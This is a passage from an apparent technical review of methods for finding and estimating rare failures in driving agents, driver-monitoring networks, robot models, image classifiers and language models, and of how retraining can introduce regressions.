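where g measures how difficult the starting condition is and h how weak the agent is. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. They reveal little about h for the final agent, but that hardly matters. Multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the ranking of the starting conditions unchanged, and the ranking is what the search uses.

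The search draws 10,000 random poses, or 1,000 random tracks, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent succeeds, the search draws a fresh batch and repeats. These are the median results for five agents of each kind:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodes to a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Average episodes to a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
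| Speed-up, counting test episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Speed-up in hours, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

The last row is the fairer measure for someone who needs a single failure, because training the humanoid predictor took 70 minutes and the search only six. A tester looking for many failures would spread the training time over all of them. A regulator without the developer's training records would also need someone to generate data from weaker agents first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ranking of estimation methods for language models also depends on how one counts the resources they use.

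The researchers also tried the simplest alternative, replaying the starts that had caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five agents. In driving, fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused training failures could occur in the ordinary tests. The finished agents drove all of those tracks safely but still crashed on about one random track in 1,000, so an agent can learn to handle every recorded failure and still fail elsewhere.

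### Turning a biased sample into an unbiased rate

The search deliberately chose difficult poses, so finding a failure in 33 episodes does not mean that the humanoid falls once in every 33. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from conditions that the tester selected more often than they normally occur.

Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability under the tester's selection. After n tests from conditions X₁ to X_n, with C_t equal to 1 if test t ended in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

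P̂ = (1/n) × [ W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + W_nC_n ], where W_t = p(X_t) / q(X_t)

If the tester picks a condition ten times as often as random testing would, each failure from it counts one tenth as much. On average, condition x contributes q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = p(x) × f(x), the same as in random testing. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as the tester has some chance of picking every condition from which the agent can fail.

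A better predictor makes the estimate less variable. Uesato and colleagues proved that the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). To sample this way, they draw a random condition and keep it with probability √f(x).

Suppose that 1% of tracks contain a hairpin bend, and that the car crashes once in 100 runs on those tracks and once in a million runs on the others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101. A thousand random tests would have a 90% chance of finding no crash. The square-root rule favours hairpin tracks by a factor of √0.01 / √0.000001 = 100, which raises their share of the tests from 1% to about half. In 1,000 tests, the car then drives about 500 hairpin tracks and crashes about five times. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0001. The other tracks account for the missing 0.000001.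 A crash on one of them is very unlikely in 500 tests, but it would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, about 100 times that of a hairpin crash.

In the real experiments, the researchers counted how many tests would put the estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The driving agent needed 750 tests instead of 11,000, and the humanoid 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those for finding a failure, because an accurate estimate needs examples of every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind.

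### When the final agent fails in new ways

All of this assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. Uesato and colleagues checked this assumption for their two tasks by comparing the estimates with brute-force measurements from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. The two agreed, which shows that the predictor missed no large group of failures in either task. But the comparison was possible only because the agents failed often enough to measure, about once in 1,000 episodes for driving and once in 110,000 for the humanoid, and nobody has a brute-force measurement for a car that fails once in 100 million miles.

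Suppose the assumption is wrong in the hairpin example. The final car has learned to drive faster than its predecessors and now leaves the road half the time on tracks with one particular long straight. Such tracks make up 0.1% of all tracks, so the true failure rate is about 0.0006. The predictor learned from slower cars, so it rates these tracks as ordinary. The search keeps selecting hairpins and may never find the new failure. If the final car no longer crashed on hairpins, the search could do worse than random testing.

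The estimate remains unbiased in this example, so its average over many evaluations is correct, but a developer normally runs only one evaluation, and its estimate is usually wrong. About 78% of evaluations with 1,000 tests would include no crash on a long straight and would give an estimate of roughly 0.0001, one sixth of the true value. Most of the others would include one such crash, with a weight of 1.98, and would give an estimate of about 0.002, more than three times the true value.

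The developer might not notice that an importance sampler has missed a region of failures. Arief, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that such a sampler can produce a failure rate that is too low while its measured error looks small. In a simple case of their theorem, a system fails when a random quantity with a standard normal distribution rises above 4 or falls below −3. The true failure probability is about 0.00138. A sampler centred on 4 produces many failures above 4, but each draw has only about one chance in 800 billion of producing one below −3. Its estimate settles at about 0.00003, which is about 44 times too low.

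Uesato and colleagues describe some safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and their humanoid predictor assigns higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random and guided tests side by side and using the random result if it contains at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But when random testing finds no failures, the developer must rely on the guided estimate without an independent check.

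Another precaution is to mix ordinary random samples into the guided ones, which keeps any single failure from getting an enormous weight. But this gives little protection against unknown failures. If 500 of 1,000 tests are random and none of those 500 reveals a new kind of failure, the 3/n rule lets the developer rule out only new kinds that occur more than about 0.6% of the time.

### Whether retraining removes the failures

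Uesato and colleagues proposed also training the agent on starting conditions that cause it to fail, but they kept the agents fixed in all their experiments, so they did not test this.

Training the driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than usual before testing them cut their failure probability roughly 20-fold. This supports training on difficult cases, but the researchers designed those tracks by hand, already knowing that sharp turns are hard. The result doesn't show that training on failures found by the predictor would help as much.

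They also used the failure estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. Even after 500,000 episodes, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it could not rank them. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. It was not the last version, because reliability rose and fell as training continued, which means that more training can bring back rare failures instead of removing them.

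Retraining the agent would also make the predictor less effective. If developers trained the agent on the failures that the predictor finds most easily, the remaining failures would increasingly be ones that the predictor rates as low-risk. Developers would need to train a new predictor on failures from the retraining run before searching again.

### Estimating failures at the scale of real use

Guided search has since been applied to commercial vehicles. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a driverless truck from Torc Robotics. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. None of 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which by the 3/n rule puts the collision rate under these conditions below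 0.15%.

The researchers then compared two ways of choosing the errors. One used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, which caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs but mostly repeated a single pattern of errors. The other trained a diffusion model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but its errors were more varied and far more likely to occur, so a developer might prefer them for retraining. Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate, because calculating that would require importance weights and the distribution of real sensor errors. Warner and colleagues instead assumed an upper limit on sensor errors.

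Rare failures matter for language models because so many people use them. These models choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them on a single try, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

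To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made a less safe copy of each model by altering its internal activations. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted them by how likely the original was to give them. Like the weaker agents in the DeepMind study, the copy is used because it fails more often. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. Some estimates were below one in a billion, which this comparison can't confirm, because getting 10,000 harmless answers implies only that the probability of a harmful one is below about 0.0003. The probability also depends heavily on wording. Paraphrasing one request raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%.

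Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested estimates for much rarer events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. They altered a model's weights to make a chosen event more common. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability below one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But the events were simple and the models small, and Yang and colleagues warn that what they observe can't reveal failures that their samples never reach.

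Some rare failures are concentrated in a few inputs, which makes them easier to measure and repair. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems that language models almost always solve. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the mistakes by one OpenAI model occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By sampling such inputs more often and weighting the results to correct for this, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to measure the failure rate. Models that were all more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

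A developer may also want to estimate the worst-case risk across far more inputs than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions (2025) estimate the probability Q that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. Their method assumes that −ln Q for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, so −ln Q is 13.8, and each tenfold increase multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. The riskiest of 1,000 queries would then have a probability of about one in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 340.

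When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of dangerous misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their misuse tests, forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, which is a more dangerous error than being too high. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured, assuming that later queries would resemble the earlier ones. They did not test the case of people who are trying to make a model fail and change their queries when the old ones stop working.

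## Driver-monitoring cameras: grouping errors by cause before retraining

A developer may have thousands of errors from an ordinary test set without knowing what causes them. IEE, an automotive supplier in Luxembourg, had this problem with cameras that watch the driver. Its networks estimate where the driver is looking, whether the eyes are closed, which way the head is turned and where the facial features are. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD, a program developed with IEE. It sorts the images that a network gets wrong into groups whose errors probably share a cause, then uses the groups to choose new images for retraining.

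IEE's gaze network sorts images of eyes into eight directions of gaze. The UnityEyes simulator draws these images and picks the horizontal angle of the head at random between 160 degrees (turned right) and 220 degrees (turned left), with every angle equally likely. At either extreme one eye is barely visible, so the network may misjudge the gaze. Only about one image in 60 shows a head within half a degree of an extreme, so a network could get all of those wrong and still be 98% accurate. It would then fail every time a driver turned her head that far.

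### Why engineers can't just look through the errors

The gaze network was right on 95.95% of 132,630 test images, which left 5,371 errors. Engineers normally look for features shared by the images the network got wrong, partly because the car safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require them to identify unsafe situations. At ten seconds per image, looking at every error once would take about 15 hours. Engineers would need to look at many images more than once, because they recognise a shared feature only by comparing images. They could easily overlook a cause that accounts for only 20 of the errors.

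Engineers can also make heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. A heatmap may explain one error, but somebody still has to look at thousands of them and notice that several highlight the same thing.

Labelling new images for retraining adds time when they are photographs from real cars, because a person has to label them. A simulator can label its images automatically because it sets the gaze angle in each one. If the network is right on 96% of new photographs, the person will have to label about 25 on average to find one error.

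### How HUDD works

HUDD assumes that images with the same cause of error make the network rely on the same neurons. People carry out three of its seven steps.

1. HUDD calculates how much each neuron contributed to each wrong answer in the test set, compares the results for every pair of images, and groups similar images into clusters.
2. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and try to name the cause.
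3. Engineers collect or generate a large set of new images without labels.
4. HUDD selects the new images that most resemble the errors in each cluster.
5. Engineers label only the selected images.
6. HUDD copies images from the smaller clusters until every cluster has the same number.
7. The network trains again, starting from its existing weights, on the original training data and the balanced new images together. Keeping the original data is meant to prevent regressions.

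For the first step, HUDD uses a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of one of the network's outputs and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it. If neuron l in one layer has relevance R_l, then neuron i in the layer before it receives

R_i = sum over all l of [ z_il / (z_1l + z_2l + …) ] × R_l

For a simple layer, z_il is the output of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron l, counting only positive weights. If neuron l has a relevance of 0.8 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to its input, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2.

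The relevance values for a whole layer form an internal heatmap. In one layer of AlexNet, the design that most of the tested networks use, the heatmap has 169 × 256 = 43,264 values. HUDD rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and measures how far apart two images a and b are:

distance(a, b) = √[ sum over all neurons of (H_a − H_b)² ]

Here H_a and H_b are the same neuron's values for the two images. Comparing heatmaps from inside the network has an advantage over comparing pixels because the inner layers tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

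HUDD starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the variation within clusters. It then chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more would barely make them tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.

In the fourth step, HUDD calculates how many new images to select for cluster i:

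U_i = (T × s) × (1 − A) × |C_i| / |C|

T is the number of test images, A is the network's accuracy on them, |C_i| is the number of errors in the cluster and |C| is the number of errors in all clusters. The factor s depends on the labelling budget, and the experiments set it to 0.3. For the gaze network, the total is 132,630 × 0.3 × 0.0405, or about 1,611 images. T × (1 − A) is the total number of errors, so each cluster gets 30% as many new images as it has errors. A cluster of 20 errors would get six.

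HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster containing the most similar error, or to the next closest cluster if that one is full. This assumes that the new images contain the same causes of error as the test set, in roughly the same proportions. If no new image shows a head turned fully left, HUDD fills the cluster for that error with the most similar images available, and engineers label images that don't help.

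The balancing step then gives rare causes as much weight as common ones. In the gaze experiment, HUDD selected 1,615 images and copied them until each of the 16 clusters had 262, making 4,192 in all. If a cluster had only six new images, each would appear about 44 times, but the network would still train on only six different pictures, as with the six umbrella images counted 101 times.

### What the clusters revealed

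Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on four of IEE's networks and on two others trained on real photographs. One of these two recognises traffic signs, and the other detects whether a person is wearing glasses. The share of errors to inspect assumes engineers look at five images per cluster.

| Network | Errors in test set | Clusters | Share of errors to inspect | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After best baseline |
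|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Drowsiness (closed eyes) | 506 | 14 | 13.82% | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.35% | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

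The face-landmark network has more clusters because HUDD ran separately for each of seven parts of the face.

Some of the gaze clusters contained eyes with a barely visible pupil, and others contained eyes whose angle was close to the boundary between two of the eight directions. In another cluster the eyes looked straight ahead, which was not one of the eight directions. More training images can help with the boundary cases, but engineers have to add a ninth class before the network can correctly label eyes that look straight ahead. HUDD's later steps don't use what engineers learn from the clusters, so unless somebody intervenes, it will also select and train on images of eyes looking straight ahead, each wrongly labeled as one of the eight directions.

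The researchers checked the clusters against a list of simulator settings they expected to cause errors, such as an angle on a class boundary or a head turned as far as it would go. A cluster passed if its images had similar values for one of these settings and the average was close to a value on the list. About 87% of the gaze clusters passed, 88% of the head-pose clusters and 57% of the drowsiness clusters. In the two head-pose clusters that failed, the people were showing white teeth, which never appeared in the training images and stand out in a greyscale picture. Teeth were not on the researchers' list, so these two clusters are the paper's best evidence for grouping errors automatically.

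Several of the researchers behind HUDD later found that it had missed some causes of error, although Fahmy and colleagues had first concluded that it identified all the distinct ones. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) reports that 71% of the listed hazards for gaze, 60% for head pose and 50% for drowsiness appeared in at least one HUDD cluster. The example that motivated HUDD was heads turned fully left or fully right, but for the gaze network it found only those turned right.

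Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether five images are enough to recognise a cause. They showed 19 PhD students random images from clusters and asked what the images had in common. The students were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with 15, although with so few participants the differences could be due to chance. More images may have made the task harder by including some that didn't belong. But the students ticked answers on a list that contained the right one, which an engineer looking at the cluster of white teeth wouldn't have.

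### Targeted images against more images

All six networks became more accurate, by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. To find out how much of the gain was due to the clusters, Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that had the same labelling budget. For both, they labelled a random selection of the new images. They retrained on all of these images in the first baseline, and only on those the network got wrong in the second. In each case, they copied the images until there were as many as HUDD had.

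HUDD beat the better of the two baselines every time, but by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. For the head-pose, face-landmark, traffic-sign and glasses networks, the better baseline achieved at least 94% of HUDD's gain without using any clusters. Training varies from run to run, so the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. For face landmarks, a network retrained with HUDD had only about a 60% chance of beating one retrained on random images.

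The head-pose and face-landmark networks were trained on six simulated faces and tested on a seventh, and the new images showed two more faces. Almost any image of a new face was probably useful to a network that had seen only six, so it mattered little which ones HUDD picked.

This can't explain the traffic signs, because the new photographs came from the same collection as the old ones. The network gained 11.08 points after retraining with 704 random photographs added to the 29,416 it had already trained on. A 2.4% increase in data is unlikely to have made so much difference. Much of the gain probably came from the additional training, which didn't require new data. Neither baseline can settle this, since both add images.

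The gaze network is the most relevant to rare failures because it was already accurate. Both baselines made it slightly worse, while HUDD reduced its errors from 5,371 to about 5,000. Choosing images by cause therefore mattered most where random new images did little to improve accuracy, but it still removed only about 7% of the errors.

The comparison may also miss HUDD's main benefit. Balancing the clusters is supposed to reduce errors with rare causes, which barely affect overall accuracy. To show such an effect, the researchers would have needed to report accuracy on new images separately for each cause.

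### One test set used twice

A further problem with HUDD's narrow lead is that Fahmy and colleagues scored the retrained networks on the same test set whose errors had formed the clusters. No test image entered the training data, so the networks could not simply memorise the answers. But HUDD chose training images that resembled the test images the network had got wrong. The test set was therefore not held out, because a held-out set must not influence the choice of training data either.

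An example shows how this can inflate the result. Suppose a network always fails in ten rare situations, each of which occurs on average once in 10,000 images, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. A test set of 10,000 images will contain about six of the ten situations, some of them more than once. If the developers collect images of those six and retraining corrects all of them, the network will make no errors on the test set. It will still fail in the other four situations, so its true failure rate will be 0.04%, or about four failures in a fresh test set of 10,000 images.

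The baselines picked their images at random, without help from the test set. The reuse therefore favours HUDD in the comparison meant to show the value of clustering, and it could account for some or all of a lead of 0.30 points. It can't account for the large gains over the original networks, because the baselines achieved most of those gains too.

The researchers could have avoided the problem by finding clusters in one half of the test set and scoring the networks on the other half. For the four IEE networks, they could also have used a simulator to generate and label a new test set.

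### Grouping images by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of a network, which a company that buys its networks from a supplier may not have. Attaoui and colleagues therefore developed SAFE, which doesn't need this access. It passes each image the network got wrong through a separate photograph classifier, VGG-16, and represents the image by 256 numbers calculated from that classifier's inner layers. It then finds groups of many images with similar numbers. SAFE therefore groups images by how they look rather than by how the network under test processed them, as HUDD does.

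SAFE took at most 3.5 minutes to find clusters and select new images, compared with up to 65 minutes for HUDD. Its clusters captured 92% of the listed hazards for gaze, 80% for head pose and 64% for drowsiness, and included heads turned fully left. After retraining, all six networks were 0.10 to 3.94 points more accurate than with HUDD. If clusters based on appearance work at least as well, HUDD's heatmaps may reveal less about the cause of an error than its designers supposed.

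SAFE can miss rare failures, though, because its clustering method treats isolated images as noise and leaves most of them out. In the head-pose experiment, an image needed at least nine close neighbours to form the core of a cluster, so engineers might never see a cause that produced only five or six errors.

SAFE also scores its networks on the test set that supplied the clusters. Its selection method is designed to skip new images whose cause of error does not appear in that set. Attaoui and colleagues explain that such images would not improve performance on the test set, which is their goal because they assume the set represents the real world. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for common errors in a large test set, but it is least likely to hold for rare failures.

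### Generating new images from a description of the cause

HUDD and SAFE can only select from existing images. SEDE, a program introduced in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022), instead uses a simulator to generate images of each cause. It starts with clusters of real photographs that a network got wrong. For each cluster, an evolutionary algorithm searches for simulator settings that produce similar images, repeatedly altering and combining the best settings found so far. SEDE collects some images that make the network fail and some very similar ones that don't.

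A second program compares the two sets and writes a rule that separates them. For example, the rule might be that the network fails when the head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. Engineers no longer have to guess what the images in a cluster have in common. They can also estimate how often drivers will be in that situation, which they can't do from a cluster or an accuracy figure.

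The rules did find weak spots. One head-pose network was right on 87.0% of random simulated images, but on only 6.2% to 79.8% of images generated from its seven rules. SEDE then generated 50 images for each rule, with labels from the simulator, and retrained the networks on them. These are the results on real photographs:

| Network | Before | Random simulated images | Images selected by HUDD | Images generated by SEDE |
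|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

SEDE beat the best alternative by 6 to 10 points, a much larger lead than HUDD had over its baselines. The untargeted images in this experiment were random simulated faces that rarely showed the situations in which the networks failed, and those from the simpler simulator also looked unrealistic, so adding them made two of the three networks worse. Targeting seems to matter more when developers can't rely on ordinary additional data to help.

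But the test is weaker than HUDD's. All 500 real photographs in the head-pose test set show the same person, and SEDE derived its rules from the ones the network had got wrong. The researchers then retrained each network three times and reported the accuracy of the version that did best on the test set. They did the same with the random images and HUDD's selection, so picking the best of three doesn't explain SEDE's lead, but it does make all the accuracies after retraining look somewhat better than they would on new photographs. A gain of 18.65 points on one person's face also may not carry over to other drivers.

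### Turning a robot's failures into demonstrations

A network needs only the correct label to learn from a misread face, but a robot arm that drops a cup needs a demonstration of the whole movement done properly, which a person would normally have to record. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren et al., 2026) automated this step for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

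VLAMotor generates random scenes in a simulator and picks those where the training examples least support the actions of the robot's model, leaving out near-duplicates. When the robot fails, a language model, GPT-5-mini, describes what went wrong and assembles a correction from 16 ready-made skills, such as locating the object again, changing the width of the gripper or retrying the grasp. Conventional software turns these skills into movements. The simulator then checks whether the object ended up in the right place. If it did, the corrected run becomes a training example, and if not, the language model receives a description of the new failure and tries again. The robot's model then trains on both its original data and the corrected runs.

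Liao and colleagues tried this on three models and four tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object on another. The original models succeeded in 92 of 1,200 simulated tests. After retraining, they succeeded in 683 of 1,200 new ones. One of the models also controlled a physical arm, and its successes rose from 0 to 46 in 80 tests, although all the added training data came from simulation.

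The later tests used unseen scenes, so the retrained models, unlike HUDD's, were not scored on the failures that had supplied their training data. The physical tests also compared the model on the same tasks before and after retraining, so they are the more convincing of the two results. But VLAMotor picks scenes in which a model is likely to fail, so the original model would presumably have succeeded more often in ordinary scenes.

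These failures were also not rare, since two of the models failed in 84% of tests even when the scenes were random. A model that fails so often may improve with almost any additional demonstrations, as IEE's head-pose network did with almost any new faces. Liao and colleagues did not retrain a model on the same number of demonstrations from ordinary scenes, so nobody knows how much the choice of failures contributed. They also did not check whether the retrained models now failed at anything the originals could do. They attributed most of the 517 remaining failures to problems such as jittery or erratic movement, which they believe require changes to the models' design or training process rather than more corrected runs.

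## Eight image networks: what retraining broke while it fixed errors

Most of the searches described so far aim to find as many errors as possible, and developers then retrain on what they find. In *See the Forest, not Trees*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2024) argue that the number of errors is the wrong target. They tested eight image networks with about 8,000 kinds of image change. The searches kept finding errors but missed many of the networks' weaknesses, and after retraining on those errors, each network's loss rose on about 30% of the changes.

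### Two problems with collecting errors

Every possible photograph can be thought of as a point on a map, with cats in the west and dogs in the east. A network that tells them apart in effect draws a border, called a decision boundary, and labels everything west of it "cat". If the border bulges too far west around cats in poor light, the network labels those cats "dog". The bulge contains countless different pictures, because a photograph can be 30% darker, 30.1% darker and so on. A search that has found one of them can report thousands more without leaving the bulge, and may never reach another bulge further south that contains cats seen from behind.

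The second problem arises when retraining moves the border east to correct the dark cats. This brings the border closer to some dogs that used to be far from it. The network still labels those dogs correctly, but turning a dog's head slightly may now move the picture across the border. Yuan and colleagues call the two properties, darkness and head angle, mutually exclusive. That term is too strong, because a better-shaped border could handle both.

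### Testing with thousands of alterations

Five of the eight networks classify general photographs, and the other three recognise faces, animals and cars. A network makes an error when an alteration that shouldn't matter changes its answer.

Yuan and colleagues say that earlier studies usually tried fewer than ten transformations, or ways of altering a picture, too few to reveal either problem. They collected 44 from previous work, including rotation, fog and 31 styles of painting, and used generative models to produce 1,944 more for each of four sets of pictures. The generated transformations included turning an animal's head and opening its mouth. The researchers kept only transformations that could cause errors.

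Eighteen PhD students checked a random sample of 750 new transformations. About 94% each changed the same property across different pictures, and 95% changed a different property from the one the students compared them with. The students did not judge whether an altered picture still belonged to its original class. Yuan and colleagues say only that they saw no unnatural images. Maryam and colleagues found that many pictures altered by generative models no longer belonged to their original class, so some of the errors here may be correct labels for the altered pictures.

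The researchers ran the search in nine ways, two of them random and the others guided by measures such as neuron coverage or the network's uncertainty. Each search tested 5,000 altered pictures, using between 10 and 1,000 transformations. Using more transformations never led to more errors, so a developer couldn't tell from the number of errors whether a test had covered 10 possible weaknesses or 1,000.

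The guided searches also got stuck. With all 1,988 transformations available, they kept producing errors but found fewer and fewer new weaknesses, and still missed some after 10,000 steps. These searches apply each new change on top of earlier ones, and keep a picture for further changes only if it raises the measure that guides them. A picture that has left a faulty region usually doesn't raise it, so the search discards that picture.

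*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) had already raised part of this problem, warning that error counts mislead because many inputs fail for the same reason. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, ranked altered images by how likely a network was to get them wrong. Their ranking generally found more errors than two methods that favour images unlike the training data, but those two found a wider variety of mistakes. The exact scores in the 2025 paper are unreliable, since some exceed the measures' maximum.

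Yuan and colleagues propose counting faulty properties instead of failing inputs. If darkening a picture can make the network fail, that counts as one faulty property, however many darkened pictures fail. Once a transformation has caused an error, their search stops using it and tries others. In most cases the search found all 1,988 faulty properties in fewer than twice that many steps.

The experiment favours this rule because every transformation was already known to cause errors. If many were harmless, the search would spend more and more of its time on them, since they would be the only ones left. Counting properties also gives a transformation that causes a failure in one of 1,000 pictures the same weight as one that causes failures in nine out of ten. Counting helps developers find different weaknesses, but they still need failure rates to decide which ones matter.

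### Why the average loss hid the damage

Yuan and colleagues first tested how often transformations conflict. When retraining lowered the loss on one transformation, it raised the loss on about half of the others. They then retrained each network on all the errors from the searches. The average loss fell for all eight networks, but the loss rose on about 30% of the transformations. Those transformations had produced relatively few errors, so they had little effect on the average.

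Suppose 90% of the errors come from darkening pictures and 10% from turning heads. Retraining could end in either of these ways:

| | Before | Ordinary retraining | Balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on darker pictures | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss on turned heads | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average over all errors | 3.8 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Average over the two properties | 3.0 | 1.55 | 0.5 |

Ordinary retraining minimises the average over all errors, so 0.39 counts as better than 0.5 even though the network now does worse on turned heads. The same problem affected the umbrella images in the original training set, and it recurs here among the errors that developers collected to fix it.

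The proposed remedy calculates a separate loss Lᵢ for each transformation i, averaged over the pictures, and minimises the sum over all K transformations:

L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

Each property now counts equally, however many errors the search found for it. HUDD copied images from small clusters for a similar reason. The remedy can work because a correct answer doesn't require a loss of zero. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the right label a probability of about 61%, which is enough to choose between cat and dog. In this example, lowering the loss on darker pictures further, to 0.1, corrects no more answers but makes the network lose its accuracy on turned heads.

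A higher loss doesn't always mean more failures either, so the researchers also applied each transformation at random and measured how often the network changed its answer. These are the failure rates for the transformation that each network handled worst:

| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary retraining | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 76.0% | 98.5% | 67.5% |
| VGG | 78.5% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
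| Inception | 85.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| MobileNet | 72.5% | 99.0% | 61.0% |
| DenseNet | 91.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| FaceNet | 88.0% | 97.0% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet | 68.0% | 85.0% | 30.0% |
| EfficientNet | 90.0% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Average | 81.2% | 93.0% | 62.3% |

Ordinary retraining made the worst case worse for every network except DenseNet. Retraining with separate losses improved the worst case for all eight, and Yuan and colleagues report that these networks kept their original accuracy on ordinary test images.

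These results are weaker evidence for the 30% figure than they may seem. That figure refers to transformations whose loss rose, and the failure rate did not always rise with the loss. The worst transformation after retraining may also differ from the worst one before, and the researchers don't give the failure rate for a typical transformation. They tested the retrained networks on the same set of transformations that had supplied the errors, so retraining may not protect a network against alterations outside that set.

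### Regressions across 16 repair methods

A network can also lose correct answers on ordinary, unaltered images. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. They used one set of images for the repair, another to choose the best repaired version and a third for the final test. Six of the methods retrain the network, two change selected layers and eight change selected neurons. The averages were:

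| Type of method | Relative change in accuracy | Share of errors fixed | Share of all test images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Retraining did best on accuracy and fixed the most errors, but it also caused the most regressions. Its average accuracy is overstated because You and colleagues give no accuracy figure when a method reduced accuracy by more than 10%, which happened five times, all with retraining methods. Methods fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases with results, and ten of those 11 involved retraining.

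Overall accuracy can hide nearly all of what retraining changes. A method called Editable Training fixed 36.49% of one network's errors but introduced new errors on 12.39% of all test images. The network had originally misclassified 3,446 of 10,000 images, so the method fixed about 1,260 and broke about 1,240. Accuracy barely changed, although about a quarter of the images had switched between right and wrong. A doctor who had learned when to distrust the old version of such a network would have to relearn this for the new one.

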